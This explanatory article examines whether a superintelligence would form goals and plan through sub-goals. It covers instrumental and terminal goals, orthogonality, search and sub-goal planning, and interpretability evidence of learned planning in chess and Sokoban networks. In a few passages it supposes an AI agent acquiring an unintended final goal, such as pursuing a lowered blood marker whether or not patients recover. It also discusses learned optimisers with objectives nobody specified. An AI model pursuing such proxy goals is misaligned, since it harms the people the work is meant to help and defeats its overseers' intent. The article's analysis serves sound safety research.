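# Whether a superintelligence would form goals and pursue sub-goals in order to solve complex problems

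## What is meant by goals, sub-goals and optimisers

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a system would have goals, and whether it would pursue sub-goals to reach them. Some writers argue that hard problems can be solved only by planning intermediate steps, and that a system able to plan this way will behave as if it wants things. Others reply that a system can use its planning skill for any goal people give it, and that a machine has no drive of its own, not even curiosity, unless its design or training gives it one. Part of the disagreement arises because writers use the words "goal", "want" and "optimise" in different senses.

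Armstrong suggests in *General Purpose Intelligence* that "efficiency" would be a better term than "intelligence", since what matters is whether a system can achieve goals in varied situations. Intelligence in this sense does not imply consciousness or feeling. Suppose a research institute gives a superintelligence the task of curing a disease that has no treatment.

### Kinds of goal

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a person who may eat chocolate just for enjoyment but gets into a car to get somewhere else. If a system's final goal is to cure a disease, obtaining tissue samples is an instrumental goal, and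 a system that found a cure without the samples would have no further reason to collect them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that philosophers often count anything that may help bring about an end as a means to it. If the end is curing a disease, the means include giving patients a drug, which causes their recovery; curing the childhood form, which is part of curing the disease; getting a licence to run a clinical trial, which is a precondition; and having backup power for the freezers, which prevents a loss that would stop the work. A means only needs some chance of helping. Under this broad definition, money or computing power is a means to a great many ends. This is the starting point for instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful.

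A sub-goal is an intermediate state or result that a system aims for in order to solve a larger problem. If the problem is to cure a disease, the sub-goals might be to find the gene responsible, then work out what its protein does, then design a molecule that blocks it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes such planning as a hierarchy, with broad goals at the top, more specific sub-goals below them, and actions the system can take directly, such as ordering reagents, at the bottom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) observes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its sub-goals as it learns, although it usually has reason to keep its final goals fixed. For example, if the suspected gene turns out to play no part in the disease, a competent system stops studying that gene and keeps looking for a cure.

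Real goals are seldom as precise as these definitions suggest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a goal can be vague, or something observers merely attribute to a system, and that progress towards a qualitative goal is hard to judge. For example, the goal "cure the disease" leaves unclear whether a drug counts if it suppresses every symptom but patients must take it for life.

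Goals can also be bounded or open-ended. A system can fully achieve a bounded goal, such as developing one treatment that works in nine out of ten trial patients, after which more effort or resources add nothing. It can always make more progress on an open-ended goal, such as giving people with the disease as many healthy years of life as possible, so more resources always help. The wording of a request does not determine which kind of goal a system has. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an enchanted broomstick must fill a cauldron. The job sounds bounded, but a broomstick that maximises the probability of a full cauldron can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it always has a reason to add another bucket of water, whereas one that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success can stop.

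### Planning and optimisers

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and comparing those consequences with a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) treat planning as one kind of optimisation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search. The person who designed it was an optimiser, because they searched through possible ways to stop a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system is optimised *for*, which is its purpose, from what it optimises, if anything. For example, the purpose of a neural network that sorts scans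 into healthy and diseased is to make few errors, but in general the network has no goal.

Armstrong uses a looser test based only on behaviour, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances has ice cream among its goals. Wanting in the behaviourist sense is a similar notion, since it means reliably bringing about an outcome despite obstacles, whatever happens inside. This test and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which requires internal search, can give different results. A program that searches through ten million drug candidates, prints the best one and halts is an optimiser by their definition, but it doesn't bring about a cure by itself. A large enough stock of learned habits might in principle steer a laboratory to the same result from many starting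 points without any internal search.

Goal-directedness, the extent to which a system's behaviour is organised around achieving a goal, comes in degrees. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) treats it as a premise that needs its own support. Perfect maximising takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real goal-directed thing, including a person, is at best what the essay calls a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards goals without consistently maximising anything. A thermostat is at the low end of the range, a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along, and a system that deftly seizes every good opportunity is far beyond both. Goal-directedness is distinct from ability, since a brilliant adviser may answer any question about a disease without doing anything to cure it.

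### How developers train a language model and make it an agent

Most of the current debate concerns language models, which are neural networks: layers of simple processing units whose connection strengths, or weights, an algorithm adjusts during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training, in which developers run the network through billions or trillions of examples. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Training usually scores the network by the logarithm of the probability it gave that word, because scoring by the probability itself would favour overconfidence. Suppose that a certain word comes next eight times in ten. If the score were the probability, a network that always gave that word 100% would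 average 0.8, while one that gave it 80% and the alternative 20% would average only 0.68. Under the logarithm, a network scores minus infinity when a word it gave zero probability comes next, and the 80/20 split has the best average score.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Developers then refine it, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, making the rewarded kind more likely. The reward may come from human judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check on whether mathematics or code is correct. Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which lets them split a problem into smaller steps. A base model given a sentence about the disease might continue it as a magazine article would; after reinforcement learning, the same network might work through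 possible mechanisms and discard the ones that fail. The reward changes the model's weights, but it does not follow that the finished model has the reward, or anything else, as its goal. Hubinger and colleagues stress that if training does produce an optimiser, the programmers have not directly specified its objective.

A language model on its own returns text and stops. Tarsney (2025) remarks in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that language models are not particularly agentic by themselves but can form part of a larger system that is. Developers build such a system, called an AI agent, by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model a memory and tools, such as a web browser or control of a computer, and runs it in a loop. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model proposes a plan, the software carries out a step, and the model revises the plan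 in light of the result. An agent of this kind could search the medical literature, analyse data, send instructions to a laboratory and try another approach when an experiment fails. Because the objective is given as text, the institute can switch the agent to a different disease without any loss of skill, which makes the agent retargetable. Its goal is at least partly in the prompt, so it is harder to say what goal, if any, the model itself has.

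### Five claims that are often run together

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank agents by the complexity of the goals they can handle. The bottom of the scale is a system with no goal. Higher up come systems that pursue a single aim, then systems that break a goal into sub-goals, and at the top a system that can also generate its own goal structures. The scale serves their purpose, which is the governance of AI agents, but a careless reader could take it to mean that a system which gets better at dividing problems will sooner or later make up goals of its own. At least five claims lie along that route:

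1. Hard problems require sub-goals.
2. A system that plans through sub-goals wants things.
3. What it wants is open-ended.
4. It will form goals that nobody gave it.
5. It will seek knowledge or complexity.

Someone can accept that hard problems require sub-goals but deny that the planner wants anything. Suppose the system, on request, prints a forty-step research programme full of sub-goals and then halts. If the second experiment fails, the system does nothing, and the scientists at the institute keep the project going by noticing the failure and asking again. Grace lists the usual reasons for expecting more than this from superhuman systems: goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it unintentionally, and "coherence arguments" may imply that a partly goal-directed system will become more so over time. None of these reasons is simply that problems have parts.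 By contrast, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even excellent prediction takes planning, because a predictor has to design experiments, change course when the apparatus proves too weak, and choose what to think about next. The disagreement is over whether a system that only answers and halts could be good enough at problems as hard as the disease.

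If the system runs as an agent, it works around a failed experiment, finds another supplier when the first runs out of reagents, and continues until a treatment passes its trial. It is natural to say that the agent wants a cure, but that want may be bounded, so that the agent files its results and stops once the treatment has passed. Persistence in pursuing a goal is not evidence that an agent wants anything beyond that goal.

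An open-ended goal may be exactly what somebody asked for. If the institute instructs the agent to give patients as many healthy years as possible, the work has no natural end, even though the agent did not invent the goal. The phrase "forming goals" often causes confusion because it has two senses. Every planner forms instrumental goals, which nobody gave it but which serve the goal it was assigned. No one told the agent to look for a second supplier, for example. The dispute is about whether an agent would also form new final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. If a certain blood marker always fell when patients recovered during training, the agent might come to pursue a low marker whether or not the patients got better. Even many examples of agents searching resourcefully for suppliers would not show that this happens.

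An agent with such an unintended goal also would not have to care about knowledge, though it would have a reason to learn the biology needed to lower the marker. Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information instrumentally, but sees no general reason for them to seek knowledge that is useless to them. He also notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. The claims do not strictly build on one another, since designers could deliberately make a system curious, and an unintended goal could be bounded.

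### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's paper is the standard source for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The main argument is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal, because the goal is only the standard for comparing plans. A search that finds a cure for a disease would find ways to spread it if the standard were reversed. The If Anyone Builds It supplement reaches a similar conclusion by contrasting predictions with goals. Good predictors converge on the same answers because there is one reality to check them against, but two equally skilled generals may fight on opposite sides.

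Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complex goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, so long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must make some very strong claims, such as that there is a goal for which a human society would be bound to fail to build an efficient system, even if it were highly motivated and had huge resources and a million years. It is hard to think of a plausible example of such a goal.

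One objection from ethics is that if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a superintelligence might discover them and act accordingly. Bostrom answers that a system could be superb at means-ends reasoning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. This answer works, though it depends on the narrow definition of intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence already involves values, and that stories about superintelligent paperclip makers are therefore highly unrealistic. This is a fair warning against treating the thesis as a forecast of what training will produce. It is a much weaker objection to the thesis as a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom says in a note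 that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal.

The thesis leaves open whether an intelligent system has a final goal at all. It assumes an agent with goals and concerns which goals those could be. Armstrong writes, "We need to assume it has goals, of course." Tarsney, who uses the thesis as a premise in setting out the case for catastrophic risk, calls it "a matter of debate, and not at all obvious" whether every system with enough cognitive ability must be an agent. The thesis also leaves open whether a goal will be bounded, since bounded and unbounded goals can each accompany any level of intelligence. It does rule out inferring a particular motive from great intelligence alone. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to be benevolent or curious needs a further reason, and the obvious place to look for one is in how people built and trained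 it.

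## Why hard problems are divided into sub-goals

The claim that hard problems require sub-goals rests on how quickly the number of possible plans grows with their length. Suppose a planner has b possible actions at every step and its goal is d steps away. Each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by b, giving b^d in total, and a planner with no way to distinguish good sequences from bad ones may have to examine most of them. With 10 choices per step and 12 steps, there are 10^12 sequences. Faster hardware helps only a little, since a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

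### How waypoints reduce search

If the planner knows two states on the way to the goal, one four steps from the start and the other eight, it can search for a route to the first, then from there to the second, and then to the goal. Each stage is four steps long and has 10^4, or 10,000, possible sequences, so the whole search covers 30,000. In general, a search with k equal stages examines about k × b^(d/k) sequences, because the numbers of sequences in the stages are added instead of multiplied. If every stage stays four steps long, the total grows in proportion to the length of the solution instead of exponentially. A 24-step problem then needs six stages and 60,000 sequences, compared with 10^24 for a blind search.

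Usually the planner has to find the waypoints first. Suppose it has 100 candidates for each of the two waypoints, which makes 10,000 pairs. At 30,000 sequences per pair, it examines at most 300 million sequences, still over 3,000 times fewer than the blind search. Reusing searches reduces the total to about two million, because one search from the start covers every candidate for the first waypoint, and one search from each candidate covers the stage after it.

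Sub-goals shorten the search only if the planner already knows something about which intermediate states are worth reaching, so that it can consider a short list of them. Without that knowledge, it would have to consider every state it can reach in four steps, of which there may be 10,000, and every state it can reach in eight, of which there may be 100 million. Searching four steps onward from each of those 100 million states takes a trillion sequences, as many as searching all twelve steps without sub-goals.

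The planner also has to be able to tell when it has reached a sub-goal. *Chapter 8*, a set of lecture notes on Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief would have to try, on average, half of the 10^20 combinations, or 5 × 10^19. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 50 tries per dial and 500 in all. In a sound safe, getting the first dial right is still part of the task, but it is useless as a sub-goal because the thief gets no sign of having achieved it.

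Simon's other example concerns two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, Tempus has to start his watch again, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces and loses only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of a call as each part is added, Tempus has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing a watch without a call, while Hora completes a subassembly nine times out of ten. The subassemblies preserve finished work, which matters in any long task where things go wrong. They don't reduce search, since both watchmakers already know exactly what to do.

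### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program that creates its own sub-goals (Newell and Simon, *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, December 1958). Its main method, means-ends analysis, is to compare the current state with the goal, pick a difference between them, and look for an action that would remove it. If the program cannot take that action yet, it makes the missing condition a new sub-goal and applies the same method to that.

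A small problem from Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, illustrates the method. A robot and a dog are in a kitchen, a cake is in the backyard, and the goal is to have the cake in the kitchen. The robot can achieve this by putting the cake down in the kitchen, but it must be holding the cake to do so, so holding the cake becomes a sub-goal. To pick the cake up, the robot must be where the cake is, so getting to the backyard becomes a further sub-goal, which the robot can achieve immediately by moving. It then picks up the cake, moves back to the kitchen and puts the cake down. The plan has four actions, and the planner never considers any involving the dog, because it works backwards from the goal and looks only at actions that would help.

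Korf (1985) states in *Macro-Operators* that dividing a problem into sub-goals works only if the planner can achieve them in some order without ever having to undo one to achieve another. Korf calls such sub-goals serialisable. Many everyday problems meet this condition, but some very simple ones do not.

### When sub-goals interfere with each other

The standard example of failure is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in 1973. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The planner can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which suggests treating each placement as a sub-goal.

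If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again before it can put B on C, undoing the first sub-goal. If it starts with "B on C", it can do that in one move, but A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the planner has to remove B and then C before it can move A. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. Because each sub-goal constrains how the planner can pursue the other, it has to begin work on "A on B", break off to achieve "B on C", and then return to finish "A on B".

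Korf argues that the problem is the choice of sub-goals rather than the blocks themselves. If the planner adds a third sub-goal, "C on the table", and builds the tower from the bottom up, it never has to undo anything. This is a fair reply for towers of blocks, but it helps only a planner that can work out which sub-goal is missing.

Chen and colleagues define goal independence exactly, using a simple planner that takes the sub-goals in some order, finds a shortest plan for each one from wherever the last plan ended, and never goes back. A problem has true goal independence if this planner succeeds with every order, and serialisable goal independence if it succeeds with at least one. If some order can also give the shortest possible plan for the whole problem, the problem has optimal goal independence. The Sussman anomaly lacks even serialisable independence with its two original sub-goals,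 since both orders fail. If "C on the table" is added as a third sub-goal, the bottom-up order works but others still fail.

Whether sub-goals can be achieved in any order or only in certain orders has a large effect on how long a problem takes to solve. Suppose that each sub-goal is easy by itself, meaning that the time to achieve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that the whole problem is then easy if the sub-goals are truly independent. If they have only serialisable independence, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The planner still has to find an order that works, and ten sub-goals have more than 3.6 million possible orders. If the individual sub-goals are hard, neither kind of independence makes the worst cases easier.

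Chen and colleagues ran the simple planner on 38 families of problems from the International Planning Competition, with the sub-goals of each problem in a random order. It returned a plan within the time and memory limits for 1,184 problems, and 590 of those plans (just under half) were valid. In 13 of the families, every plan it returned was valid. These figures probably understate how many problems have a workable order, because the planner tried only one order for each problem. They also come from puzzles and logistics tasks written for a competition, so they are weak evidence about how often a superintelligence's problems would divide cleanly.

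When a problem can be divided into sub-goals, dividing it makes it much easier to solve. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and serialization of classical planning problems* (2012) proves that many benchmark families are solvable in low polynomial time when the goal is a single fact, such as the location of one package. A planner that splits a longer list of goals into single facts, and otherwise searches blindly, competes well with a more sophisticated one. Chen and colleagues note that the delivery company UPS moved more than 20 million packages a day in 2024, while the best general-purpose planners struggled with a simplified delivery problem of 100 packages. Their own program, MOOSE, solves small training problems one goal at a time, works backwards through each plan to find which facts mattered, and turns the results into general rules. One such rule is that a robot holding an object where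 the object belongs should put it down. MOOSE solved nearly all of the test problems, over 20% more than its rivals. However, the test used families in which finding a plan is easy and only finding the shortest one is hard.

### Finding and learning sub-goals

Rubik's Cube is a harder case than the blocks. The obvious sub-goals are to get each small piece into its correct place, but placing later pieces generally disturbs the earlier ones. Blind search is hopeless, since the standard cube has about 4 × 10^19 states and a computer making a million twists a second would take 700,000 years on average to solve it. Korf looked for a measure of progress to guide the search. He used the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube, which has only 3.7 million states, so a computer can work out how far each one is from the solution. He tried four natural measures, such as the number of pieces already in the correct position,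 and none was useful as a guide. The states that scored closest to solved were further from the solution than average.

A problem always has a trivial sub-goal, which is to reach a state one move closer to the solution. Korf notes that a solver can recognise such a state only by brute-force search or by looking it up in a table of every state. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that a problem "has no sub-goals", when it may only lack sub-goals that a solver can use with a reasonable amount of time and memory.

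Korf's remedy is the macro-operator, a fixed sequence of moves that the solver treats as a single action. A macro for the cube may disturb pieces that are already in place, but by the end it has put them all back and placed one more. The solver keeps a table with a column of macros for each sub-goal, one macro for each situation that can arise at that stage. The number of macros is the sum of the column lengths, while the number of states they cover is the product. With six sub-goals and ten situations each, for example, 60 macros would cover a million starting positions. Learning the macros takes about as much time as solving a single scrambled cube without them. Macros make solutions longer, in the worst case as long as the shortest solution multiplied by the number of sub-goals. On the full-size cube, Korf's program still came close to the average human solver or did better.

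Another way to get sub-goals is abstraction, in which the planner solves a simplified version of the problem and then fills in the details. According to *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993), Korf (1987) and Knoblock (1991) found that abstraction can reduce search from exponential to linear. Knoblock's paper, *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, gives assumptions sufficient for this reduction. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) explains that the most important are that the sub-problems are smaller and that filling in the details does not undo what the simplified plan achieved.

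Knoblock gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. The planner can ignore the doors at first, because the robot can open them along the way. If the task is to close a particular door, however, ignoring doors is a bad simplification. Knoblock calls designing good simplifications, or abstractions, by hand "largely a black art". His program, ALPINE, generates an abstraction for each problem in at most a few seconds, and in his tests this led to less search and shorter solutions. ALPINE cannot guarantee that a simplified plan has a workable detailed version. For example, a plan to cure a disease by blocking a protein fails if no safe molecule will block it, and the researchers then have to return to the outline and try another approach.

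A system can also learn useful intermediate steps through reinforcement learning. In the options framework, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999, an option is a course of action lasting several steps. It has a rule for choosing actions, a set of states where the system may start following that rule, and a condition for stopping. "Go to the door" might start anywhere in a room and stop at the doorway. The system learns an option's value much as it learns a single action's, by adding the reward it collects while the option runs to the estimated value of the state where the option ends. Later rewards usually count for less. If each option lasts four steps, a 12-step problem takes three choices, and with ten options available at each choice, there are 1,000 sequences to compare.

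Someone or something still has to produce the options. A designer can name the doorway as a sub-goal and reward the system for reaching it, or a program can look for states that many successful routes pass through. Neural networks can also learn from solved problems to propose sub-goals, choosing distant ones where a problem is easy and nearer ones where it is hard. Learning takes a lot of computation, but the system can reuse what it learns on later problems. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) points out that an option appears worthless if its reward arrives further in the future than the system can look ahead.

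### Sub-goals that bring no immediate progress

Building a microscope makes new observations of a cell possible, but doesn't itself reveal anything about the cell. Many designs for automated science use some form of a rule that selects each experiment by how much information it is expected to yield per unit of cost. Hassoon and Dredze construct a problem in which any planner that follows this rule fails if it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

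The planner has to find out whether a hidden fact is true. It can always run a cheap test that is right slightly more than half the time. It can also build a series of tools, each of which requires the one before and reveals nothing by itself. The last tool makes possible a test that is always right. Suppose there are d + 1 tools and the planner looks only d steps ahead. As far as it can see, building the first tool wastes money, whereas the cheap test offers a little information. It therefore runs the cheap test. The same comparison recurs at every step, so it never starts building the tools.

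For example, suppose the planner looks one step ahead, building each of the two tools takes 3 units, and running each test takes 1. Building the tools and running the exact test takes 7 units. If the weak test is right 51% of the time, a planner that relies on it needs about 5,600 tests on average to be 99% sure of the answer. That number roughly quadruples each time the test's advantage over guessing halves, so a weak enough test can make the short-sighted planner arbitrarily wasteful. Hassoon and Dredze prove that such a problem exists for every fixed horizon. A planner that looked two steps further ahead would solve this problem, but a longer series of tools would make that planner wasteful too.

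Hassoon and Dredze also ran simulations in which the hidden system was an electronic circuit and the decisive measurement required two tools. With a budget of 30 units, the planner that maximised immediate information built no tools and failed in all 100 trials. Their own planner, CG-Plan, estimates how many more units it will need to reach the goal, including those for any tools it still lacks. It succeeded in all 100 trials, using 9.2 units on average. When they made the hidden part of the circuit easy to observe from outside, the first planner succeeded without tools, using about 3 units, so its method fails only when the hidden part is hard to observe directly.

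Looking further ahead could solve this, but the computation required grows as b^d, where b is the number of available actions and d is the number of steps. With 11 actions, an exhaustive search examined 135 possibilities per decision at two steps, 1,571 at three and 18,661 at four. Random exploration was worse. When the weak test was almost uninformative, a planner that acted at random one time in ten failed in every run. It used most of its budget on the weak test, and when useless tools were available, most of the tools it built were useless. A method that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones found the right tools, using 300 simulations per decision in the standard problem and 3,000 when there were five tools to build. A planner can therefore arrive at these sub-goals through general search if it has enough computing power.

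However, Hassoon and Dredze gave both CG-Plan and the simulation method a large advantage by providing a complete map of which tools make which measurements possible. Researchers working on an untreated disease have no such map, and finding out which instrument would help may be most of the work. Hassoon and Dredze also acknowledge that they designed their problems to defeat short-sighted planners, and that they have not shown that such deep chains are common in real science. They suggest testing this by checking whether systems can rediscover known results using only the evidence available at the time. If most discoveries need just one or two preparatory steps, a planner with modest foresight will seldom get stuck.

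### Sub-goals without wanting

Sub-goals save search when useful waypoints exist, the planner can find and recognise them without too much computation, and progress towards one doesn't keep undoing progress towards the others. A solver may also need less search because it has already learned good responses, as appears to be true of neural networks that play strong chess without searching through future moves. Hard problems therefore don't necessarily require sub-goals, but for many long problems the saving is so large that a practical solver will almost certainly use sub-goals of some kind. This is due to the structure of the problems and doesn't show whether the solver wants anything. The General Problem Solver, for example, could set itself sub-goals, and further sub-goals to achieve those, though there was no reason to think it cared about the outcome.

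## Whether trained neural networks plan ahead

Newell, Shaw and Simon programmed the General Problem Solver to set sub-goals, but nobody writes such a method into a modern neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts well or earns reward. The resulting network might work out where its actions would lead and pick those with good consequences, or it might rely on an enormous stock of rules of thumb, such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight" in chess. Both kinds of network may play the same good moves, so researchers have to look inside a network to tell which kind it is.

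### Probing and intervention

As a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number called an activation. In probing, researchers record the activations for many inputs and label each input with a fact, such as which way a game-playing network will later push a certain box. They then train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information. Researchers usually keep the probe simple so that it can't compute the answer itself. As a check, they train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on activations from a copy of the network with random weights, and see how much worse it does.

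Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information about future moves is present in the network, not that the network uses it. For example, a chess network might represent that a square is poorly defended. Because pieces often land on such squares two moves later, a probe could use that representation to predict the later move even if the network never computed it.

Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by intervention, which means changing some activations while the network is running and observing the effect on its output. They can set an activation to zero, replace it with the activation from a slightly different input (activation patching), or push it towards a chosen value (steering). A general drop in performance is weak evidence, since damage almost anywhere can cause one. The evidence is much stronger if researchers alter a supposed plan and the network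 then carries out the altered version.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through future moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search program. The network receives one position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter to a decision.

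Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn captures it, and then gives checkmate with a rook on a different square. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, the square where the rook will land should already affect its choice of first move. To test this, the researchers replaced the network's activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this in layer 10 for the destination of the player's second move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the largest reduction from any other square averaged only 0.55.

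They also found a component that often carries information from the destination of the later move back to the destination of the first. One number, out of about 1.5 million similar ones in the network, controls that transfer. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

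These puzzles were hard positions chosen because they seemed to need look-ahead, so the network may well rely on rules of thumb in other positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which is part of what "search" usually means. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the same network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

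Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. All the signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker than in the ones the network solved. But 87% of them involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Finding a working planner in a network therefore doesn't establish that the system is strongly goal-directed, because the network can still act on a habit that conflicts with the planner.

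### Amortised planning

Leela's network had an unusual opportunity to learn look-ahead because it learned from the results of search. During training games, a search program explores continuations from each position and makes more visits to moves that look promising. The network then learns to predict each move's share of the visits. If 800 of the search's 1,000 visits went to a knight move, training pushes the network's probability for that move towards 80%. This is called amortisation. The computer does the search during training, and afterwards the network produces something close to the search's result in one pass.

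In the best-known example, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional engine that does search. Their network played at close to grandmaster level with no search program attached. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead internally. The result therefore doesn't show that planning is unnecessary for strong chess.

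Amortisation can remove planning or hide it, depending on what the network learned. If the network recognises a familiar kind of position and retrieves a good move, all the planning happened before the game. If it has learned a compressed form of look-ahead, it still plans during the game, but in activations that people need special tools to read. Leela's network appears to do some of both.

Whether a system searches or relies on stored responses affects how easily people can give it another goal. A programmer can make a game-playing search program try to lose by reversing the scores it gives to positions, but a network that has only stored good moves needs new training. Stored responses are also least reliable in situations unlike those in training. A system looking for a cure for a disease that has none can't draw on past searches that found one. It could still have learned more general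 skills, such as choosing informative experiments, and these might include planning.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

A network can also learn to plan without a search algorithm to imitate. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement learning alone, over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no model of the game's rules and no planning program, but gave it a memory laid out like the board and three rounds of internal computation per move.

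Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Nobody had specified which box should go to which target, so these pairings amount to sub-goals that the network formed on its own.

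The arrows also changed as the network computed. In some puzzles the network first drew a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. In others it reassigned boxes to different targets. It seemed to extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which can make the search much smaller. With 10 choices per step, two six-step searches that meet in the middle cover about two million sequences, compared with a trillion for a single twelve-step search. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, the extra rounds of computation brought the decoded plan closer to what the player later did.

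To test whether the plans affected the network's behavior, the researchers built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the shorter way. They then steered its activations to represent the longer one, and counted an intervention as a success only if the network solved the level that way. The table shows how often this happened when they steered each layer, compared with steering of similar strength in random directions.

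| Layer steered | Player's path: plan | Player's path: random | Box's route: plan | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results varied a lot between repetitions, but the gap in the third layer is hard to explain unless the network acts on the plans. During training, the network also began to benefit reliably from extra computation time only after these representations had formed.

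This is the clearest evidence that reward alone can produce planning. It is weakest on how the network evaluates routes. Bush and colleagues show examples of the network dropping bad routes, but they do not identify the standard by which it ranks them. It is therefore uncertain whether the network is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Sokoban is also unusually convenient to study, because the network's memory matches the board square by square and the researchers could guess which concepts to look for. They found signs of planning in a second game and in a second type of network, but it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

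### Planning in language models

Pre-training can reward a language model for planning, even though it scores the model on one word at a time. Human writers plan, so a model predicts the middle of a sentence better if it can anticipate where the sentence is going. Rhyme is a good test of planning because the last word of a line constrains the words before it.

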